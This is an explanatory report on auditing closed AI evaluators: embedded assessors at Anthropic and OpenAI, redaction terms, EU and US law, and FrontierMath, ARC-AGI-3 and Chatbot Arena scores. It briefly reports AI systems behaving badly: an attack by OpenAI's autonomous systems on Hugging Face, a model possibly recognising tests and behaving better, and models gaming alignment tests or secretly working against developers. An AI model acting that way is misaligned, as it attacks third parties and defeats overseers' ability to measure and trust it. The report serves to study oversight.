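On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". It said that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so outsiders examine the material and publish their reasoning instead. Anthropic asks that they hold no equity in the company they examine.

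According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people from METR work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

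Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The daily work is similar, but bank examiners get their authority from the government they work for, and a bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support embedded auditors, including their funding, access and independence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. It states that the redaction terms let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it printed a table of the important evidence it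 could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't weigh it for themselves, which is a serious loss because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The terms also allowed METR to compare Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

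A factor of 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below 2, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. The public sentence was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain it was. An outsider could not have learned this by testing Anthropic's models. Revealing it required access to the private report and the right to publish a number from it.

With the same access, METR reached a different view of a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, 113 days later, which is a long time for a warning about models that improve this quickly.

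### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. He made the promise after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details the terms of one agreement.

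| Assessor | Subject | Does the work reach OpenAI's own evaluators? |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Yes, but only a selection of them |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | In part: METR looks for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed |
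| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | In part: Apollo sees test results and monitoring records, and runs its own tests |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Not as a stated aim |

Transluce's pilot is the closest of the four to an audit of a closed evaluator. For six weeks from early December 2026, its staff work at OpenAI and review the scope and quality of selected alignment tests. They can study many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also read the models' raw reasoning and run some of their own tests on a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant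 it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions.

Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its team, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though Transluce can also go to the committee directly.

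Transluce has editorial control of its report, with two restrictions. First, OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may disclose whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Second, Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a test for deception worked on the released models but failed on a newer internal one that had learned to recognise it, Transluce could tell the board committee, which gets the full report, but not the public. If the test also failed in this way on a released model, Transluce could publish that result.

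Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will publish two reports. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of a finding that only employees know about.

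OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. Goodfire is less clearly independent than the other assessors. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its findings, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these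 relationships over time. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI adopted voluntarily, but insists that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

METR may also test OpenAI's monitors, which watch for misbehaviour and are a kind of evaluator. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitoring and has preliminarily agreed to another assessment.

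All these agreements are about safety. None requires a developer to disclose the evaluator used to support a commercial claim, such as that a program runs faster or a forecast is more accurate. An auditor of such a claim can reuse the agreements' terms, but will have to negotiate without the public pressure that followed the incidents of 2026.

### Two objections

In September 2026, soon after the companies made their promises, the Washington think tank Brookings published an article whose title states the first objection, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*. The article asks how to ensure that the results of this access are useful.

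One of METR's earlier reviews shows why the question is a good one. Anthropic had written a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work or oversight, and gave METR the unredacted text and other materials. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but found weak reasoning in several places. It also doubted that Anthropic's test for misaligned behaviour was sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the test had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

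METR had full access to the argument for safety, but some of its confidence still came from events outside the company. A more useful agreement would have let METR plant known misbehaviour in a copy of the model and count how often the test caught it. If the test caught 18 cases out of 20, readers would have a rough measure of its sensitivity. Auditors of any closed evaluator should likewise negotiate for particular experiments and ask for whatever access those experiments require.

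According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that auditors use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. She also said that an auditor who tests a model without its surrounding software may miss what makes it work, since a weaker model with better software can outperform a stronger one.

The second objection, made by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" what AI companies say about the risk of losing control of AI. Their claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Cotra, a researcher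 at METR writing in her own name, would rather have outsiders investigate open questions, as scientists do, and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

She gives three reasons for publishing. Competitors could copy safety methods that work, which are hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from fast progress, could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the auditors, so a company would benefit less from hiring a friendly one.

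Cotra's objection is weaker for claims about performance. "This kernel runs 23 percent faster" is precise enough to test once the auditor has used a claim table to work out what "faster" means. A claim such as "no significant acceleration" is much closer to what she has in mind. Given such a claim, an auditor should first ask the company to commit to a scale and a threshold, and certify nothing until it does.

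Cotra's remedy, open science, is hard to carry out. She accepts that redactions and limited staff rule out perfect transparency, and notes that the report on the Hugging Face attack described METR's methods but not the prompts or code. Six weeks after her essay, METR published the Anthropic study without most of its best evidence, presumably because it preferred a conclusion with little public evidence to no report. That seems right for a single urgent question. If it became regular practice, the public would have to rely on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which would be an improvement but would still fall short of the openness Cotra wants.

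### What the law can compel

All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent. The European Union and three US states have created duties that apply without it, though lawmakers wrote them with safety in mind.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to forcing an owner to open an evaluator. It covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge the provider's compliance with the Act. For the most capable models, this documentation must also describe the provider's evaluation strategies and results, including criteria and metrics. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Office can appoint independent experts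 and request access to the model through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

Article 92 refers to access to the model. The Commission could argue that a provider's private test counts as one of the "technical means and tools", or that it needs the test to understand the documentation, but a provider could dispute both. A demand for information under Article 91 is probably the safer way to get the questions, scoring rules and logs. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must also protect trade secrets, so a successful demand would let officials and their experts examine the evaluator, but the public might learn only the outcome.

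The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (2025) is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model that poses the most serious risks. For every relevant test, the report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. It should do so, because if a scoring program marked 5 percent of answers wrongly, five random samples would have only a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of including such an error. With some exceptions, signatories must also have qualified outsiders test these models, but those outsiders need not examine the company's own tests.

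California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved. They may redact trade secrets from these documents. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers, who may be the most likely source of news about a faulty test. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). In both states, a developer can meet its disclosure duties while keeping every test closed. A state lawsuit over a misleading statement might expose a test, but only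 after someone had grounds for suspicion.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028. An auditor can hardly judge a developer's safety work without looking at the tests behind it, so these audits could give independent people some access to closed evaluators every year. How much the auditors can establish will depend, as in a private contract, on what they may demand, who picks and pays them, and what they may publish.

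These laws would be of little help to an auditor of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, because Google's data-centre simulator is not a general-purpose model and the claim that the rule recovers 0.7 percent of computing capacity does not concern catastrophic risk. Consumer-protection law may be more useful for ordinary performance claims, since the US Federal Trade Commission can demand documents from a company that it suspects of deceiving customers. A private auditor cannot do this and needs the owner's agreement, unless competition law obliges the owner to share.

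## Checking a score on a secret test set

An auditor with access to a secret test needs to find out who has seen its items, whether anyone held some back, how the developer ran the model, and whether the answer key is right. FrontierMath is a useful example because it has had trouble with all four. It has several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, collected from expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Each has a definite answer, often a whole number, so a program can mark it.

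In December 2024 OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had scored 25.2 percent on FrontierMath. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2 percent, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

### Who owns the items and who has seen them

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but its contract prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding until around the o3 announcement. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support but not the terms. The terms became public in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch AI had not told contributing mathematicians about the funding.

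According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems that form the core of the test. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but many never heard this, and Epoch AI accepts that it should have been more systematic about telling them.

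Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said there was a verbal agreement not to use the material in training. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had nonetheless used its access when training o3 and had no answer by publication. Nothing here shows that OpenAI did. But the developer with the highest score had access to the problems, so anyone who took "unpublished" to mean that no developer had seen them was wrong.

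The promise also covered only training. A developer can keep such a promise and still score dozens of candidate models on the test, then continue with whichever does best. It can also study the worked solutions and commission practice problems in the same style. An auditor would want a written promise that covers these uses, a list of the staff who could open the files, and the dates they opened them. The auditor would also ask for a search of the training data, although a text search that finds copies can easily miss a paraphrase or a translation.

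Ownership also determines who can give an auditor access to the problems. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but it may not show the questions and answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. An auditor who wanted to check o3's score by reading the problems would therefore have needed consent from OpenAI, which reported the score.

### What a holdout set can detect

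The 50-problem holdout set was Epoch AI's main remedy. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, so Epoch AI could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had. This rules out copying the answers, but it is weaker protection than hiding the questions too, because a company with the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them.

If access to the solutions had inflated o3's score, the model should do worse on the held-out problems. But two scores on different problems will differ a little by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is *p* = 0.25 on both the 250 problems that OpenAI has in full and the 50 in the holdout set. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

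√(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/250 + 1/50)) = √(0.1875 × 0.024) = 0.067,

or 6.7 percentage points. About 95 percent of chance gaps are smaller than 1.96 standard errors, which is 13 points. So if the model scores 25 percent on the 250 problems, the auditor can't distinguish a lower holdout score from bad luck until it drops to about 12 percent. That means solving 6 of the 50 problems, when a model with no unfair advantage would solve 12 or 13.

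Even this overstates what the holdout set can detect. If access really added 13 points, the measured gap would reach the threshold only about half the time. Access would have to add about 18 points, most of o3's score, for the auditor to have a better than 80 percent chance of noticing.

A larger holdout set helps, but less than one might expect:

| Problems held out, alongside 250 seen ones | Smallest gap that stands out from chance |
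|---|---|
| 50 | 13.1 points |
| 100 | 10.0 points |
| 250 | 7.6 points |
| 1,000 | 6.0 points |
| No limit | 5.4 points |

The last row isn't zero because the score on the 250 seen problems is uncertain too. With that few seen problems, no holdout set of any size could reliably reveal a 5-point boost. Detecting one would take about 576 seen problems and 576 held-out ones, together nearly four times as many as FrontierMath had. Expert problems are expensive, so a holdout set for a test like this will reveal gross cheating but not a modest advantage. Running the model several times doesn't solve this, because most of the uncertainty comes from which problems happen to be in each set.

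The holdout set is much better for answering the simpler question of whether o3 was far ahead of earlier models. A score of 25 percent on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and even the low end, 13 percent, is well above the 2 percent that earlier models scored. An auditor should therefore report the holdout score as well as the gap, since that score is the best available estimate of what the model can do without having seen the solutions.

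The comparison is fair only if the holdout set and the set available to the sponsor are equally hard. The simplest way to arrange this is to draw the holdout set at random from the finished pool, with the same share from each level of difficulty, before the sponsor receives anything. Epoch AI was still finalising its holdout set after OpenAI announced the o3 score. If problems added later tend to be harder, a model will score lower on the holdout set even without cheating, and the gap could be mistaken for evidence of it. An auditor can correct for this by running models from developers that never had access. If those models also score 8 points lower on the holdout set, 8 points is a reasonable estimate of the difference in difficulty, though a rough one with only 50 problems.

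The label "private" can also be misleading. Epoch AI uses it for 290 of the original 300 FrontierMath problems because the public can't see them, but OpenAI can see most of them. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that this set is not the holdout, and that results for the holdout did not seem to be public when the post appeared.

Auditors can also measure contamination by writing fresh problems to match an old test, as the GSM1k study mentioned earlier did, or by changing the numbers or wording of existing problems and seeing whether scores fall. Bansal and Maini note in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that GSM8K scores drop significantly under such changes. Both methods need someone who can read the original questions, so with a secret test the auditor has to negotiate for access or ask the owner to write the new or altered problems.

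A more radical approach is to use questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The questions can be public because there is no answer key to leak. GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems tested, solved about 2 problems (3 percent) on a budget of $300 per problem. The method works only where a machine can check an answer that no person knows, so it can't test most of what people want AI to do.

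Sending test questions to a developer's servers also exposes the questions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how Epoch AI avoided this with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2. Because DeepSeek publishes its models, Epoch AI could run this one on servers belonging to another company, Fireworks. The connection failed so often that Epoch AI had to use only 100 randomly chosen problems, which widened the score's margin of error. This method doesn't work for models that run only on their developers' machines.

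### Whether both sides ran the same test

Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. OpenAI had reported 25.2 percent. The gap does not suggest contamination, because OpenAI had access to most of the problems in both tests, so any benefit from having seen them should have raised both scores.

Epoch AI offers three possible explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. It may have let the model compute for longer. Or the difference may come from the test set, since OpenAI used 180 problems from November 2024 and Epoch AI used 290 from February 2025. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* discusses a similar gap, where OpenAI had reported 32 percent on the test, and says OpenAI was probably reporting its best internal version, while Epoch AI had only the public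 one.

An outsider can partly test these explanations with arithmetic. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because scores on samples of 180 and 290 problems would differ by more than about 7 points by chance only one time in 20. The change of problems probably doesn't fully explain it either. A score of 25 percent on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the later collection includes the earlier one, a model that solved only those 45 would still score 15.5 percent on the 290. The remaining explanations are the scaffold, the computing time and the model version, and no one can separate their effects unless OpenAI releases its run logs.

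The claim "o3 scores 25 percent on FrontierMath" described a model and a setup that customers couldn't buy. An auditor should include the test setup (the prompts, tools, computing budget and surrounding software) in the claim and ask whether users get the same setup.

Epoch AI's records show how many small choices go into a setup. The models it tests may run Python code, but each call must finish within 30 seconds. A model must submit an answer once it reaches 660,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the conversation ends at a million. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because newer models kept running out, and it re-ran some of them. Scores from before and after that change are not strictly comparable.

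Connection failures can affect a score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 9 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, for a score of 19 percent. Epoch AI marked 3 other problems wrong because requests to Google's servers kept failing. If the model had solved all 3, it would have scored 25 percent. Epoch AI discloses these failures, but a reader who sees only the leaderboard would not know about them.

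The clearest evidence on setups comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model must work out the rules and goal for itself. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to figures from the test's organiser, ARC Prize, quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

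ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference using the model's predecessor. With the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

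| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting hardly matters with the adapted setup. The model scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapted setup than with maximum effort in the standard one. The best adapted run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

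OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent, which many people compared with the 7.8 percent of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the older score came from the standard setup, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like figures are 62.7 percent for Astra and 7.8 percent for Sol. OpenAI had an obvious reason to prefer the higher Astra figure. The mistaken comparison exaggerated a real advance, since the like-for-like figures still show an eightfold improvement.

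I don't think an auditor should call either setup the right one.

ARC Prize uses the standard score to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and the adapted score to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A customer who will use those features cares more about the adapted score, while a buyer choosing between developers needs all the models tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them.

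### Whether the answer key is right

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. On June 12 it released a second version of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it had corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42 percent.

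Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A missing condition in a question can change its answer, and an error in the answer key makes the program mark correct answers wrong. On the corrected test, every model's score rose and the rankings stayed similar, presumably because the faulty problems had lowered them all. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, with 87 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 percent on Tier 4. Only OpenAI has special access to the problems, so Fable 5's results are good evidence that a model can do very well without it.

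Earlier estimates of the error rate were much lower. Digital Applied (2026) reports that early human reviews found about 1 problem in 20 that needed correcting. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, written before the AI-assisted review, says that the institute knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of problems and assumed 10 percent to be cautious. The institute estimated that models could reach at most 70 percent of the test, attributed 10 of the remaining 30 points to errors, and concluded that about 20 percent of the problems were probably too hard for current models. With errors in 42 percent, faulty problems could account for all 30 points, including the 20 attributed to difficulty.

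Secrecy may have delayed the discovery. Very few people could see the problems, and the contract stopped Epoch AI from showing them to others without permission. Thousands of mathematicians and students would have tried a public version, and some would have complained when their answers didn't match. OpenAI could see most of the solutions, but its record score gave it little reason to proofread them.

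The other reading is that any test this hard would have had such errors. Checking a problem can take a specialist days, so few volunteers would have done it. FrontierMath offers a little evidence for this. Epoch AI published ten of the problems as examples in February 2025, and one had a wording error that it didn't fix until January 2026. Several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written. Digital Applied notes that Epoch AI has also compared FrontierMath's original error rate to those of other major benchmarks such as ImageNet, which is public. But that comparison depends on what counts as an error, and a mislabeled photograph is much easier to find and fix than a faulty math problem.

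Both readings are probably partly right. The review succeeded when AI became good enough at mathematics to do the tedious checking, which would have helped with a public test too. But anyone could have reviewed a public test, whereas the FrontierMath review had to wait until Epoch AI decided to do it. To its credit, Epoch AI did the review and published the result, which an owner that relied on its test for advertising might not have done.

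An auditor can estimate the error rate from a random sample. Suppose specialists solve 20 random problems without seeing the official answers, then investigate every disagreement. They should find about 2 faulty problems if the true error rate is 10 percent and about 8 if it is 42 percent, so the sample would easily have shown that the 10 percent assumption was too low. But the estimate depends on how well the reviewers detect faults. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, an earlier second review of 35 FrontierMath problems found 2 wrong answers and 6 problems with missing assumptions. That is 23 percent, well above the 10 percent Epoch AI later assumed but only about half of what the full review found.

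Easier tests allow a more direct check. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the organisers of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved independently. An official answer that two people reach without help is very unlikely to be wrong. Doing this for Tier 4 would mean paying two mathematicians for days of work on each problem.

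A model that has memorised a secret answer key will repeat the key's wrong answers, which a model that solves the problems itself should seldom produce. An auditor could take the problems whose official answers Epoch AI changed in 2026, look up what each model answered before the change, and count how often it matched the old, wrong answer. Some matches would not come from memorisation, because a model can make the same mistake as the problem's author or guess what a badly worded question was meant to ask. The auditor would therefore compare OpenAI's models with similarly capable models from companies that never had the key. If OpenAI's models matched the wrong answers much more often, that would be stronger evidence of contamination than a gap of a few points on 50 problems. The check would require only old run logs and the list of corrections, both of which Epoch AI should have.

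### Test owners that also sell training data

Many tests have no answer key. If the task is to write a helpful reply, for example, people have to judge which of two replies is better, and the score depends on their taste. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards use private questions and expert judges to rank models. Some of those models come from Scale AI's own customers, such as OpenAI and Cohere.

Bansal and Maini argue that this creates two problems. The company has a financial reason to design tests that suit its customers. And even if everyone acts in good faith, the people who write the training data may also judge the models, and will tend to like replies that resemble their own.

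Bansal and Maini tested the second problem in a simulation, with AI models in place of the human experts. GPT-4o played the staff of one data company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the staff of another. They chose these models because Chatbot Arena users rated them almost equally. Each simulated company answered the same 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained one model on each set of answers. Both companies then judged the two trained models' replies to 805 new questions.

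| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Each judge ranked its own customer first. Chatbot Arena used Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into a single number. On that scale, the GPT-4o-trained model led by 7 points under one judge and trailed by 81 under the other. Developers have boasted about leads of 5 to 20 points. The simulated companies had not leaked any test questions or tried to favour anyone.

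The size of the effect may not carry over to real companies. A single AI model has a consistent style, while a data company employs many people whose preferences differ and should partly cancel out. But a real company may give its staff a style guide, which would make their preferences more alike. The Claude-trained model also won 55 percent of all the judgments, so it may have been the better model. If it was, the near-tie in GPT-4o's judgments would partly reflect GPT-4o's bias in favour of its own customer.

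A data company accused of favouring OpenAI over Cohere could fairly reply that its customers compete with each other, so it can't favour one without harming another, and that an unreliable leaderboard would damage its reputation. This reply doesn't rule out bias against a developer that buys no data from the company. Wanting to protect its reputation also doesn't correct a bias that the judges don't know they have.

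Bansal and Maini propose that testers disclose their financial ties and separate the staff who sell data from those who run tests, as banks must with some of their divisions. Disclosure can be short and specific. For example, Epoch AI states that xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and provided computing credits, that it signed no confidentiality agreement, and that it publishes all results regardless of performance. Grok 4's score of 2 percent on Tier 4 makes that statement easier to believe.

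Separating the staff matters more to an auditor than the statement does, and the auditor can check whether the separation works. People who have never worked for the company can judge a random sample of the replies again, without being told which model wrote each one. If the customers' models consistently do better with the company's judges than with the outside judges, the difference is an estimate of the bias. With 800 comparisons per group of judges, a difference of about 5 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance, and the bias in the simulation was more than twice that.

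## Finding out how many attempts went unpublished

A score can be too high even when the test is sound, the answer key is correct and the judges are neutral. If a developer tests many versions of a system and publishes only the best result, that result is probably partly due to luck. An auditor can't tell from the published score how many attempts were made, so they have to find out some other way.

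### Why the best of many attempts is too high

Every score contains random error, because a test uses a limited sample of questions or voters. In a single attempt, the error is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, but choosing the highest of several scores favours attempts in which the error raised the score.

Suppose a developer tests *N* equally good variants whose true score is *μ*. Each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error *σ*. The highest score will on average be

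*μ* + *σ* × *c*(*N*), where *c*(*N*) = *N* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*.

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a value drawn from it falls below *x*. The integral adds up the ways one of the *N* errors can land at *x* while the other *N* − 1 land below it. A good approximation is the value of *x* at which Φ(*x*) = (*N* − 0.375)/(*N* + 0.25). For 27 variants, Φ(*x*) = 26.625/27.25 = 0.977, which gives *x* = 2.0. The best of 27 is therefore about two standard errors too high, or 20 points if the standard error is 10 rating points.

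| Variants tested | *c*(*N*) | Average inflation if *σ* = 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

The first few extra attempts cause most of the inflation in the reported result. Going from one attempt to three adds more than going from ten to fifty.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points as well, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, and the best of 27 will measure about 28 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck, so the developer has found a better model but overstated its score by about 14 points.

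### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It turns these "battles" into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model a strength *π* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). A model rated 20 points above another wins about 53 percent of the time.

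Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 random battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. They found no private variants from academic labs.

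These counts are estimates, because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a launch, so other companies may have tested just as heavily at other times.

Another problem was that the Llama 4 entry differed from the model people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and released more than 2,000 battle results for public review.

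Singh and several of her colleagues disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. This let them run an experiment in which they submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The reported margins of about 21 points, if they are 95 percent intervals, imply a standard error of about 11. Identical models would then differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a developer that published only the higher score would gain four places by luck.

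They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 3 percent of the time, so some of it is probably real.

### What the users' prompts are worth

A company that tests more variants also receives more prompts from Arena's users. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 percent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7 percent. When the researchers went from testing one variant to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

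Arena's choices also affected the shares. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 percent of battles in a day, while those from the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3 percent. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring a model can also distort the ratings, because prompts change over time and its rating is still based on the old ones. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the final ranking.

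Old prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

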